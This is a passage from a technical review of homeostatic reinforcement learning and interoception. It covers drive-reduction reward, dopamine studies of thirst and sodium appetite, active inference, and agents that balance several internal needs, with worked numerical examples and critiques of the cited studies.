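The internal state still changes by the true amount, $K_t$. With the same drive ($n = 4$, $m = 2$), a bird with a thirst of 3 and no other need gets a reward of $9 - 4 = 5$ from a unit of water that it tastes. A unit through the tube gives no reward, because the estimate is zero, but it still lowers the thirst to 2, so the next unit the bird drinks gives a reward of only 3. If half of each unit comes by mouth and half by tube, the bird senses half a unit and the reward is $9 - 6.25 = 2.75$. The bird learns more weakly and pecks more slowly, but stops after the same total amount of water. Basing reward on the estimate also fits the timing of dopamine, since dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, long before digestion.

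The simulation reproduces the rise and fall of pecking in the group that could drink. The rise comes from learning and the fall from satiation. Keramati and Gutkin point out that ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, while feedback models explain only the fall. The result for the tube group is less impressive because it follows directly from setting the estimate for unsensed water to zero.

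The repair also weakens the equivalence proof. The rewards added up because the drive after one step was the drive before the next, which is no longer guaranteed when the formula uses an estimate. Keramati and Gutkin say the proof holds as long as the estimate is unbiased, but that isn't quite enough when the drive is curved. With a squared drive, for example, random errors in the estimate reduce the average reward by their variance, so an agent would undervalue food whose effect it estimates unreliably.

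Later models let the agent correct its estimate with experience, by moving it a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the effect that the body registers:

$$\hat{K} \leftarrow \hat{K} + \epsilon\,(K - \hat{K})$$

Some evidence from mice supports this. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues that separated a fluid's effects in the mouth from its effects after absorption. The mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

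### Sodium appetite and dopamine

Rodents normally avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium. Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, simulated this with an agent that could drink salt water or do nothing. Starting from severe depletion, the agent learned within about 20 trials to drink almost every time. After about 80 trials its sodium level passed the set point, so drinking became punishing and the agent stopped until natural losses made salt rewarding again.

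They then simulated a 2019 experiment with three groups of sodium-depleted mice. One group received salt water directly into the stomach before a drinking test, another had a strong salty taste in the mouth throughout the test, and the third received neither. The stomach infusion made no clear difference to how much the mice drank, while the constant taste reduced it. The model reproduced this pattern. In the constant-taste condition, the agent tasted salt whether or not it drank, so it came to value doing nothing about as much as drinking.

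The infusion result is harder to reconcile with McFarland's birds, which drank less when water reached their stomachs without drinking. Uchida and colleagues started the infused agent halfway to its set point, so it must reach the set point sooner than one that starts from zero. The model probably reproduces the mice's behavior only because the test is short and the learned value of drinking lags behind the body's needs.

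Another simulation tracked both water and sodium and matched how mice chose between bottles of water and salt water, including that thirsty mice also drink some of the salt water. Uchida and colleagues took the drive's exponents from the 2014 paper without testing alternatives, so these results provide little evidence about the drive's exact shape.

In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023), Alexia Duriez and colleagues tested the theory against dopamine responses as well as behaviour. They began with a ten-minute test in which sodium-depleted rats chose between sodium chloride and either potassium chloride or lithium chloride. When potassium chloride was on offer, it made up about a tenth of what the rats drank, and the modellers tuned the agent to match that figure. The tuned agent also reproduced the rats'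 roughly equal preference for sodium and lithium.

Without tuning the agent further, they compared its reward prediction errors with dopamine recordings from the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that receives input from midbrain dopamine neurons. When depleted rats received ten infusions of sodium chloride into the mouth, the first five triggered more dopamine release than the last five, and the agent's prediction errors also fell. Sodium and lithium both triggered dopamine release, while potassium did not, and the agent's prediction errors showed the same pattern.

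This is the most direct evidence from the brain for the theory, but it is weaker than it looks. The modellers found no statistically significant difference between rats and agents, but the recordings came from only five or six rats per condition, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. They also scaled both sets of numbers so that the first value in each comparison was 1, which left the model only one ratio to match for the infusions. The lithium result follows from an assumption that lithium and sodium taste the same to a rat, although there is independent evidence for that.

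The model makes a riskier prediction about lithium chloride, which tastes salty but contains no sodium. If a sodium-depleted rat can drink both sodium and lithium salts, about half of its salty mouthfuls restore no sodium, so it should learn to value the taste at about half its true worth and drink more before it is sated. If it has only lithium, it should drink at first and then lose interest within a 25-minute test. Duriez and colleagues propose testing these predictions in future experiments. Lithium chloride also makes rats ill, so an experimenter would have to show that the rats had learned it was useless rather than harmful.

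The newest study is *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (Ozawa, Nakagawa and Uchida, 2025, *npj Science of Food*). According to the University of Osaka's *The brain decides what tastes good according to the body status* (2025), thirsty mice and salt-restricted mice showed opposite patterns of liking for water and salt, and their dopamine responses were also reversed. A reinforcement learning model that included both water and sodium balance accounted for the change. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports a large dopamine response to water in thirsty mice and a much smaller one in sated mice.

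These findings support the idea that need changes reward. They don't favour drive reduction over the older models that multiply reward by deprivation, because both predict more dopamine when an animal is needier. The models differ above the set point, where drive reduction makes further intake a punishment. In rats with plenty of sodium, however, salt in the mouth leaves dopamine at its baseline instead of lowering it. Duriez and colleagues suggest that the baseline is too low for a dip to show. If so, these recordings can't distinguish between the models.

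### Saccharin, overeating and drugs

Animals work for saccharin even though it contains no calories. On the taste-based account, its sweetness leads them to overestimate how much it will benefit their bodies (artificial agents can exploit a satiation signal in a similar way). If animals correct their estimates, saccharin should become less attractive with experience. Keramati and Gutkin cite a 2012 study by Beeler and colleagues in which taste without nutrition lost its power to reinforce.

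Overeating rich food is harder to explain, because this food really does contain calories and the animal is already full. Keramati and Gutkin add a palatability term $T$ to the reward:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t) + T$$

$T$ is zero for ordinary food and positive for very palatable food. For example, if the drive is the squared gap and a food with $T = 4$ supplies $K = 1$ unit of energy, an animal at its set point gets a reward of $-1 + 4 = 3$ for eating. At one unit above the set point, the reward is $-3 + 4 = 1$. At two units above, it is $-5 + 4 = -1$, so the animal stops eating there. In general, the animal behaves as if its set point had moved up by $T/2K$. In the simulations, agents with access to such food preferred it to ordinary food and settled above the original set point.

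The term $T$ is a patch more than an explanation. The motivation for it is evidence that stimulating opioid receptors in the brain increases the intake of fatty food, but nothing in the theory determines how large $T$ should be or which foods should have it. Adding it also abandons the theory's definition of reward as a reduction in drive. Behaviour alone can't identify what has gone wrong, because in the model an animal that underestimated its energy level by $T/2K$ would eat in exactly the same way. The term does yield one testable prediction, that of two equally palatable foods, the one with more energy per portion should raise the defended level less.

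The shifted set point also bears on the dispute over whether bodies have set points or only points of balance, called settling points. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the mathematics is the same either way, but this holds only while conditions don't change. Unlike a fixed set point, a settling point can move when the food changes. Once the theory includes $T$, its effective set point depends on the food available, much as settling-point theorists had claimed.

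One of *eLife*'s reviewing editors also objected early on that obesity and drug use plainly don't serve homeostasis, and asked whether this undermined the theory's basic assumptions. Keramati and Gutkin answered with the overeating simulations and left addiction to later work. They suggested that repeated drug use might raise the set point, which would explain tolerance. Yoshida and colleagues report that a later model of cocaine addiction, built on an allostatic version of the theory, reproduces escalating intake and relapse that depends on the dose. If the set point can move, the theory can explain why an addict keeps taking a drug, but reducing the drive then no longer keeps the body healthy.

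Researchers have extended the theory to depression, in which some patients lose their appetite and others eat more. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, multiplied the deviation in the drive by a factor $\eta$, meant to represent how strongly a person senses a need. With a low $\eta$, simulated agents got less reward from each meal and ate less often. But with a single nutrient, $\eta$ scales every reward by the same factor. In an agent whose choices depend on the size of learned values, this has the same effect on behaviour as making the choices more or less random. The study contains only simulations, so it can't show whether patients differ in how strongly they sense a need or in how randomly they choose.

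### Incentive salience

The psychologist Kent Berridge's theory of incentive salience separates what an animal has learned about a cue from how much it currently wants what the cue predicts. Keramati and Gutkin write it as

$$r(s, \psi_t) = \psi_t \, r(s, 1)$$

Here $r(s, 1)$ is the value the animal has learned for a cue $s$, expressed as if the animal were in a standard reference state, and $\psi_t$ is a factor that depends on its current need. Hunger raises the factor for food, so a food cue becomes more attractive without any new learning.

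One *eLife* reviewer complained that Keramati and Gutkin had "merely reinvented the incentive-salience wheel", because in both theories animals respond to learned cues without a present need. Keramati and Gutkin replied with the ethanol experiment, in which the rat's temperature is still normal when the cue appears, so the incentive-salience factor $\psi_t$ doesn't explain why it warms up. This reply seems right, at least about the formula.

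The evidence on salt favors incentive salience. An animal that has learned to avoid a cue for intensely salty water can start to seek the cue as soon as the animal is short of sodium, even if it has never been short before. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't reproduce this switch, because it has to relearn the value of salt in the new state. The multiplication above doesn't explain the switch either, since a positive factor can't make a negative value positive.

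The failure seems to come from the learning algorithm more than from the definition of reward. The 2014 paper also outlines a model-based agent, which predicts the outcome $\hat{K}$ of each action and calculates the resulting drive reduction from its current state. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, such an agent would value a unit of salt at −1 when it is at its set point and at 5 when it is 3 units short, without tasting any salt in between. It would need to know beforehand that a salty taste indicates sodium. Duriez and colleagues assume such an innate estimate, because the first taste of salt triggers dopamine release in depleted rats. But neither they nor Keramati and Gutkin simulated the sudden switch with a model-based agent.

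*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different solution, in which an animal learns separate values for food, water and other rewards and weights them by its current needs. Its preferences can then change as soon as its needs do. Dopamine responses to cues also depend on need. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, mice learned one tone for food and another for water, and their dopamine neurons responded to the food tone according to hunger and to the water tone according to thirst. But the mice had been both hungry and thirsty during training, so the experiment doesn't test a need that is new to the animal.

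### The predictions of 2014

After a reviewer questioned whether the theory could be proved wrong, Keramati and Gutkin listed five predictions. The shape of the drive implies that reward rises and then falls with meal size, and discounting implies that an animal takes a helpful outcome before a harmful one. Animals should also be able to learn to prepare deliberately for a disturbance, and thirsty animals should reach satiety faster when more of their water comes by mouth. Finally, when a lever suddenly delivers less food per press, the animal should press in a short burst before settling at a new, higher rate.

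The burst occurs because the animal still expects the larger portion. In the simulation, a press yields 1 gram during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. After the change, the agent waits as long as it normally would between large portions, gets a small one, and has to press several more times to reach its set point. A feedback model that acts only when the level falls below a threshold goes straight to the higher rate of pressing, without a burst.

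The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, which gathers the evidence for the theory, cites no direct test of any of the five predictions. Experiments since 2014 have mostly examined whether dopamine responses change with an animal's needs. The prediction about meal size would be the most useful to test, because if it failed, that would count against the claim that too much of a needed thing is punishing.

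## How an agent senses and predicts its internal state

An agent needs both interoception and an internal-state model to value salt correctly the first time it runs short of salt. Interoception senses the shortage, and the model predicts how salt would change it. Many agents work without this prediction, but very few can do without sensing their needs in some way, because the value of a food depends on how hungry the agent is.

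### Why the agent must observe its needs

Suppose an animal finds one unit of food each day. On half the days it is 2 units short of food, and on the other half it is at its set point. What it does today has no effect on tomorrow. With the drive from earlier ($n = 4$, $m = 2$, no other needs), eating gives a reward of 3 when the animal is hungry and −1 when it is sated. Leaving the food gives 0.

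If eating earns a reward of 3 on hungry days and −1 on other days, and half of all days are hungry days, an animal that senses its hunger eats only on hungry days and averages 1.5 a day. An animal without that sense can't tell the days apart, so it averages 1 if it always eats, 0 if it never eats, and something in between if it eats at random. Even with its best policy, it earns a third less than the first animal. If only one day in four is a hungry day, always eating also averages 0, so the animal gains nothing from the food. More experience doesn't help. When half the days are hungry days, the learned value of eating settles at 1, the average of 3 and −1, which is not the actual reward on any day.

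Yoshida and colleagues therefore describe the agent's state as a pair, one part internal and one part external. Each part changes by its own rules, and the two interact where the surroundings contain a resource. Combining them gives the agent more states to learn about. For example, a robot with 100 floor positions and 101 possible battery readings has 10,100 states.

In their 2014 simulations, Keramati and Gutkin let the agent observe its internal state exactly. They suggest that noisy observation might help explain disorders of self-perception such as anorexia nervosa. Bodies probably never have exact readings. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes the interoceptive system as estimating hidden bodily states from the signals they produce. These signals can be ambiguous, since a stretched stomach may hold bread or only water.

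### Reading the gauges

A model-free agent senses its internal variables and gets the value of each action from a table or a neural network. It predicts only total future reward. This still allows some anticipation. For example, the simulated rats that learned to warm up before an ethanol injection relied only on learned values.

The weakness appears when the body changes. Suppose the robot's battery ages and each step now uses two units instead of one. With 25 units left and the charger twenty steps away, the robot would still head for the charger based on its old values, but it would stop on the thirteenth step. Those values don't represent the drain rate separately, so the robot can't correct just that number and has to relearn the values from experience.

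An agent also needs more than its current readings when they leave out something important, such as where the food is today. It can sometimes work this out from how its readings have changed, but that requires memory. A recurrent neural network provides memory by feeding part of its activity back in at the next step.

### The 2025 bandit experiment

Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested such a network on a bandit task, named after the slot machine, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. There were three arms and food was behind one of them. Choosing that arm produced food with probability 0.9, and the other two never did. At each step the food moved with probability 0.01. The agent could also rest. It had no view of the arms, and its only sense of how things were going was its energy $x$, which changed as

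$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.05 + 0.12\,I_t$$

where $I_t$ is 1 if the agent ate and 0 if it didn't. The set point was 0, the drive was $x^2$, and the reward was 100 times the fall in drive, less a small penalty for any action except resting. The agent died if its energy left the range from −1 to 1. Otherwise the run ended after 2,000 steps.

With these numbers, an agent that starts at the set point starves after about 20 steps without food, but it also dies if it eats fifteen meals in a row. It has to eat on about 42% of steps to keep its energy steady. Choosing arms at random gives food on only 30% of steps, so its energy falls by an average of 0.014 per step and it starves after roughly 70 steps. Sticking to one arm also fails, because the food moves about twenty times in a full run.

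The agent therefore has to notice when the food has moved. A single miss is weak evidence of this, because even the correct arm gives no food one time in ten. If the agent has just eaten, the chance that the food has moved is 9% after one miss, about 53% after two in a row, and about 92% after three.

Yoshida's network had a recurrent layer and received the current energy reading and the agent's last action. Another version received the last four readings instead of one. Yoshida compared these with a baseline that received the current reading without the last action, and with a conventional design that received the reading, the last action and the last reward. At intervals during training, Yoshida froze the connection weights and measured how long each agent survived.

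The baseline never survived for long. In Yoshida's example run, it stayed alive only while the food stayed at one particular arm. The conventional design, which also received its last reward, soon reached the 2,000-step limit. With either one reading or four, Yoshida's network survived longer than the baseline, and in an example run of the four-reading version, its choices followed the food as it moved. Because the weights were fixed during these tests, the agents must have adapted through changes in the network's activity. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow training of the weights produces a network that can then learn quickly without further changes to them.

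In earlier work on meta-reinforcement learning, Jane Wang and colleagues had given the network its last reward as an input. Yoshida's agent could learn without this input because two successive energy readings determine the homeostatic reward. If energy rises from −0.40 to −0.33, the reward is $100 \times (0.16 - 0.1089)$, or about 5.1. If it falls to −0.45, the reward is −4.25. A network that receives one reading at a time has to remember the previous one to make this comparison. The version that received four readings at once didn't have to, and it performed better. The agent that received the reward directly learned fastest.

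For finding food, the change in energy is in one way a clearer signal than the reward. Every meal raises energy by 0.07, whatever the agent's state, but the reward for a meal changes sign at the set point. A meal that raises energy from 0.40 to 0.47 earns a reward of about −6.1, even though the agent chose the arm with food.

The last action matters because energy also falls by 0.05 when the agent rests, and because a rise in energy indicates that some arm gave a reward but not which one. The network outputs only action probabilities, so it has no automatic record of the action taken. Yoshida says the baseline excludes the last action but does not say that it excludes the recurrent layer. The comparison is therefore better evidence that knowing the last action helps than that memory does.

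Survival also does not show that the network had an internal-state model. An agent could follow a crude rule of resting when energy is above the set point and otherwise repeating the last arm if it gave food or moving to the next if it didn't. While the food stays in the same place, this rule finds food on 75% of tries on average, well above the 42% needed. It uses the last action and the change in energy, without making any predictions.

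### Implicit world models in mortal agents

The bandit experiment grew out of a broader argument in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024). Horibe and Yoshida note that researchers who want an agent to explore usually build in a motive by hand, such as a bonus for novelty. They argue that living things have the more basic goal of avoiding death by keeping their internal variables in range, and that curiosity and knowledge of the world might develop because they serve that goal.

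Horibe and Yoshida's proposed mechanism draws on meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses an external observation, its last action and its last reward. A homeostatic agent with a body already has counterparts to these in its perception of its surroundings, its sense of its own movements and its interoception. Adding recurrent connections might therefore be enough for it to learn how to learn. Wang and colleagues had found that such recurrent networks can behave as though they plan with a model, even when trained with a model-free algorithm. Horibe and Yoshida infer that a homeostatic agent with recurrent connections could acquire an "implicit world model", meaning a model held in the network's activity rather than in a separate component.

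Horibe and Yoshida discussed this hypothetical architecture at a 2024 workshop, without experiments. Yoshida's bandit experiment supports part of it, since the agent learned to try other arms without a novelty bonus, but it didn't test for a world model. One test would be to check whether the food's location or the next energy reading can be decoded from the network's activity, and then to alter that activity and see whether the agent's choices change accordingly.

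*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the idea some theoretical support. According to its theorem, any agent that performs well enough across a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and better performance or longer sequences of goals require a more accurate model. The result depends on that range of goals, so an agent with one energy level to maintain might get by on something like the crude rule above. A body with many needs in changing surroundings comes closer to the theorem's conditions, though a drive function still isn't the same as a large set of separate goals.

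### Forecasting the body and the world

Yoshida and colleagues propose a "partially model-based" agent, which has a model of its own body but not of its surroundings. In the bandit, such an agent could calculate from the start that at an energy of −0.6 it would survive seven more misses and die on the eighth. With the same kind of model, the robot could calculate the reward for docking at 20 units of charge even if it had only ever docked at 70. It could also reuse what it had learned about the floor, because the routes don't depend on its battery level.

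This division of knowledge suits machines, because their makers often know the hardware better than the place where it will work. A machine can also learn a model of its body's dynamics, such as one that predicts how hot a walking robot's motors will get. Yoshida and colleagues propose the partly model-based problem as a direction for research but do not report testing it.

A full planner also forecasts the surroundings. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step and has 22 units left. The charger is 20 steps away, and there might be another charger nearby. The planner predicts that going straight to the known charger would leave 2 units, while a single step aside and back would leave none, so it doesn't explore. With 60 units, it could explore first. A model-free agent might learn the same caution, but only by running low on charge, and it wouldn't survive the most instructive cases.

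Yoshida and colleagues point out that if the agent knows everything about its body and surroundings, the task becomes one of optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best sequence of actions for a known system. Unusually, the objective depends only on the internal state, while most actions change only the external state, so the agent has to regulate its body by moving to places that will change its internal state. They describe such an agent as foraging for "control forces" rather than rewards.

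The best plan may temporarily move an internal variable further from its normal value. In a fever, for example, body temperature rises above normal, but this helps to clear an infection, so the total deviation over time is smaller. An agent that only corrected its present deviation would cool itself down.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, describes regulation without using reward. The agent has a generative model, which specifies how hidden states of its body and surroundings produce its sensations, and a probability distribution over the states it should occupy. It acts to keep its surprise low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of a state's probability, $-\ln p(H)$. Since an agent usually can't compute surprise directly, it minimises an upper bound on it called free energy.

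Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory by proposing that the probability of an internal state falls off exponentially with its drive:

$$p(H) = \frac{e^{-D(H)}}{Z} \quad\text{so that}\quad -\ln p(H) = D(H) + \ln Z$$

They leave out the constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one drive is subtracted from another, so the homeostatic reward is exactly the fall in surprise:

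$$r = D(H) - D(H') = \ln\frac{p(H')}{p(H)}$$

In the earlier example, an animal whose hunger fell from 2 to 1 earned a reward of 3. In the new terms, a hunger of 1 is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as a hunger of 2.

Keramati and Gutkin interpret $p(H)$ as the distribution of internal states that a species has come to occupy through evolution. Unlike an accurate forecast, $p(H)$ gives hunger a low probability even for a starving animal in a desert, which is very likely to be hungry tomorrow. The formula doesn't depend on evolutionary history. Any drive that grows fast enough with deviation can be turned into a probability distribution in the same way, so the equivalence translates one theory into the other without being evidence for either.

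The theories differ more on how a deviation leads to action. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* explains bodily regulation by analogy with movement. The brain sends down a prediction of what the body's sensors should report, such as a certain blood pressure. This prediction acts as a command, because reflexes change the body until the sensors' reports match it.

How strongly the agent responds to a signal depends on precision, the weight it gives the signal based on how reliable it judges the signal to be. Suppose the preferred temperature is 37 °C, a sensor reports 36 °C, and the agent gives each a weight of 1. Its best estimate is then 36.5 °C. The push to warm up is the sensor's weight times the gap between the report and the estimate, or 0.5. If the sensor's weight is only 1/9, the estimate is 36.9 °C and the push falls to 0.1, so the agent does little to warm up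 and stays cold.

In *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference*, Tschantz, Barca and colleagues (2022) simulated three kinds of regulation, each with its own generative model. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes how each kind works for body temperature. In the homeostatic version, reflexes respond to a change after it happens. Adjusting the precision of the temperature error made the agent more or less sensitive to such changes, and could make regulation fail.

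In the allostatic version, the set point depends on what the agent infers about its surroundings, so a cue can trigger a response in advance. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* describes the same process in general terms. A higher-level prediction, such as a likely encounter with an enemy, temporarily changes the belief that serves as the set point, and the heart and hormones prepare the body for a fight. The goal-directed version adds a planner, which predicts the temperature each course of action would lead to and favors courses of action that end near the set point.

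These versions run from reflex to planning in much the same order as the designs above. The simulations show that one formalism can describe all of them. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) had proposed the same for Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed behaviour. The simulations don't show that active inference regulates temperature better than reinforcement learning, because they were a proof of principle, not a comparison of the two methods.

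Precision and preference are also hard to tell apart from behavior alone. An animal may neglect its hunger because it gives the signal little weight or because it only weakly prefers being fed. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) treats these as separate mechanisms. The distinction matters for psychiatry, where researchers have fitted active inference models to patients' data and inferred disturbed interoceptive precision in depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

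### What each approach needs in advance

| Design | Supplied by the designer or by evolution | Left to experience | What it forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Drive function, set points, gauges | The value of each action in each state | Total future reward |
| Recurrent | The same, plus memory and a record of the last action | The policy, and how to infer hidden facts from past readings | Future reward, and possibly more |
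| Partly model-based | The same as model-free, plus how the body changes | Where resources are and how to reach them | The internal state, for a given intake |
| Full planner | Drive function and set points, plus models of body and surroundings | The models, if the designer doesn't supply them | Internal and external states |
| Active inference | Preferred states and the form of the generative model | Beliefs about the present state, and often the model's numbers | Sensations and, when planning, future states |

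Every row in the table includes a preference that the agent doesn't choose. Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts it in the drive function, and active inference puts it in a probability distribution. Someone still has to specify that 37 °C is better than 30 °C, even when "reward" is replaced with "expected state".

Model-free reinforcement learning and active inference differ in what the agent needs besides the preference. A model-free agent can start without a model and learn from its mistakes, which do little harm in simulation but could kill a living agent. An active inference agent needs at least a rough generative model before it can act sensibly. The planning version of active inference gives the agent a built-in reason to explore, because it scores each plan partly by how much uncertainty the plan is likely to remove. Yoshida's agent, by contrast, had to learn through training that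 trying another arm was worthwhile.

According to Keramati and Gutkin, free energy theory describes what an organism computes, and their own theory describes an algorithm for computing it. They also note that active inference relies on approximations to make its probabilities manageable, and that reinforcement learning is only as good as its learning algorithm. *Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) proposes a framework, "interoceptive AI", that can include both kinds of model. It contrasts the framework's focus on how internal states provide a context for behaviour with active inference's focus on how an agent updates its beliefs. The choice between reinforcement learning and active inference probably makes little practical difference for an agent with one well-measured variable, but it should matter more when the measurements are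 poor.

### The interoceptive machine framework

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) proposes an architecture for artificial agents that combines ideas from both traditions. Candia-Rivera defines interoceptive signals by their function, regardless of their source. Such a signal must represent the agent's condition relative to its viability bounds, influence which actions the agent chooses, and take part in regulation over several timescales. An estimate of the agent's own uncertainty could meet these criteria, but a laptop's battery icon does not and would count as "passive telemetry".

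The architecture has three modules. The homeostatic module keeps the internal variables in range by subtracting a cost from the reward for the agent's task:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,c_H(v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ stands for the internal variables, $c_H$ measures how far they are outside their preferred ranges, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The allostatic module predicts the internal variables and adds up the expected threats to them, giving later threats less weight. Candia-Rivera calls the result an artificial "gut feeling". It can make the agent more cautious or lead it to gather more information, without changing its goals. The third, "enactive" module rewards exploration, including actions that help the agent learn how its own body responds. It is the most original of the three, since most curious agents explore only their surroundings.

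A final rule chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the three modules' scores, with weights that shift according to the agent's condition. Candia-Rivera says that basic stability takes priority over exploration and that success at the task can't make up for severe internal instability, but the equations don't guarantee either. With $\lambda = 1$, a task reward of 10 outweighs an internal cost of 5. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an action that scores −1 for homeostasis, 0 for allostasis and 4 for exploration totals 0.2, which beats doing nothing at 0. Survival takes priority only if the designer makes the cost or the homeostatic weight grow steeply near the viability bounds.

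Another equation runs into the problem of the animal that can't sense its hunger. It makes the probability of an action proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Q(s_t, a_t)}{\tau(v_t)}\right)$$

where the internal variables affect only the "temperature" $\tau$, which controls how random the choice is. The value $Q$ depends on the external state $s_t$ alone. In the two-state example, an agent without a sense of hunger learned a value of 1 for eating and 0 for leaving the food. It would eat 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.25. No positive temperature brings the figure below half, even when the agent is full. The repair is simple: the value has to depend on the internal variables as well, as it does in ordinary homeostatic reinforcement learning.

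Candia-Rivera lists four measurable requirements for an interoceptive agent. The agent should estimate its internal state, keep it within bounds, adjust its learning or exploration to its uncertainty, and change its goals when its internal state changes. Yoshida's bandit agent kept its energy within bounds in the example run, though it received its energy reading directly instead of estimating it. It also switched between seeking food and resting, which is at least a simple change of goal. It is unknown whether the agent represented its uncertainty.

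The framework's central claim is that the three modules have a greater benefit together than the sum of their separate effects. Candia-Rivera proposes testing this by comparing agents with one module, each pair of modules, and all three on tasks that combine physical disturbances, changing conditions and risky exploration. The evidence he cites for the general idea comes mostly from animals and people. For instance, damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, disrupts the normal relationship between heart rate and reaction time. This suggests that bodily signals affect how brains make decisions, but the benefit of combining the modules in a machine is still a prediction.

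## How an agent handles several needs at once

An agent with two needs has to find a source for each, and also decide which need to serve first and when to switch.

Suppose an agent lives in a corridor with food at one end and water at the other, ten steps apart. Every step uses one unit of food and one of water, and every step spent at a source supplies six units. A round trip includes 20 steps of walking. If the agent spends $n$ steps at each end, it uses $20 + 2n$ units of food per trip and takes in $6n$, so it breaks even at $n = 5$. If its visits are shorter, it spends too much time walking and slowly starves, while longer visits leave its other need unmet for longer. Even at five steps per visit, it goes 25 steps without food, so its food level swings by 25 units.

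*The Long-Term Efficacy of "Social Buffering" in Artificial Social Agents* describes this "two-resource problem" as a standard, minimal test of how an agent chooses between needs. An agent that follows the obvious rule of going wherever its need is greater dies in this corridor. If it is at the food and equally hungry and thirsty, one mouthful makes thirst the greater need, so it leaves. At the water, it drinks for at most two steps before hunger is greater again. Its visits never get longer, so it takes in at most half the food it uses.

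Some social robots use a rule with two additions, which *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* gives as

$$M_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_i < L \\ D_i + w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot acts on the need with the highest motivation $M_i$. It does not act on a need $D_i$ below the threshold $L$, and $w_i$ is a bonus for a need that something nearby can satisfy. With a bonus of 15, the corridor agent stays at the food until its thirst exceeds its hunger by more than 15 units. It settles into six-step visits, and on each trip it takes in 36 units of food and uses 32. The same bonus would be too small in a corridor twice as long.

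A learning agent could find the right length of visit by itself, as long as it discovers both sources. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues point out that needing both complicates exploration, because an agent that has found water must keep drinking while it looks for food. They suggest that novelty bonuses could supplement the homeostatic reward, and that existing model-based exploration methods would need changes because the rewards depend on the agent's internal state.

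### Drives with priorities

Early robot designs handled competing needs by giving them priorities. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006), Konidaris and Barto represented a robot's goals as drives on a comparable scale and let their priorities change during the robot's lifetime. Each drive produced its own reward signal, so the robot could use existing methods for balancing several rewards. When a resource was scarce, the system strengthened the drive for it, since an agent should set off for water sooner if water is hard to find.

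Laurencon and colleagues object that this design sets the robot's priorities from outside and penalises actions that don't follow them. They prefer to let the agent learn which need to serve first. The equivalence proof supports them, because an agent that maximises the discounted reduction in a combined drive already serves its needs in whatever order keeps total deviation lowest. A penalty for ignoring a priority might speed up learning, but it can also make the agent depart from that order.

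Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, put the priorities into the reward instead. Their simulated robot had three drives (hunger, fatigue and curiosity) and one behaviour to satisfy each: eating, resting in a shelter, and interacting with an object. It wandered until it met an object, then chose a behaviour. It learned by an actor-critic method, in which one set of neural networks (the actor) chooses behaviours, another network (the critic) estimates future reward, and the critic's prediction errors train both. The reward was

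$$r_k = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{(d_{k-1} - d_k)\cdot\hat{r}}{|d_k|}$$

where $d_k$ is the list of drives after the $k$-th behaviour, $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the set point towards $d_k$, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the robot meets objects.

For small changes, this formula weights each drive by its current size. With hunger at 0.8 and fatigue at 0.4, a small reduction in hunger earns twice as much as an equal reduction in fatigue. But dividing by $|d_k|$ also makes the same reduction earn more near the set point. If we leave out the factor for $\lambda$, a fall in a single drive from 0.9 to 0.8 earns 0.125, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 1. Keramati and Gutkin's drive has the opposite effect, making food more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

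Cos and colleagues trained the robot in three worlds, with twenty runs for each condition. In the ideal world, every object allowed every behaviour, and the robot came across an object about every other step. In the abundant world, small objects were food and larger ones were shelters, and the robot came across one every three or four steps. In the scarce world, each object allowed only one behaviour, and the robot came across one every ten steps. After training, the robot needed an average of 11 behaviours in the ideal world, 18 in the abundant world and 26 in the scarce world to get from severe need to a comfortable state.

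The trained robot served its largest drive first 72% of the time in the ideal world and 65% in the abundant world. It chose at random a fifth of the time to explore. In the scarce world, it mostly did whatever the nearest object allowed. Serving the largest drive first works better here than in the corridor because the robot doesn't have to travel between known sources.

Cos and colleagues conclude that scaling the robot's rewards strongly influences its strategy, but the experiment doesn't show this, at least for the scaling by $\lambda$. Within each world $\lambda$ is constant, so it multiplies every reward by the same number and can't change which policy is best, although it may change how fast the robot learns. The opportunism in the scarce world more likely comes from the objects, since any behaviour an object didn't allow was bound to fail. A robot with an unscaled reward would have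 been a useful comparison.

### One learner or several

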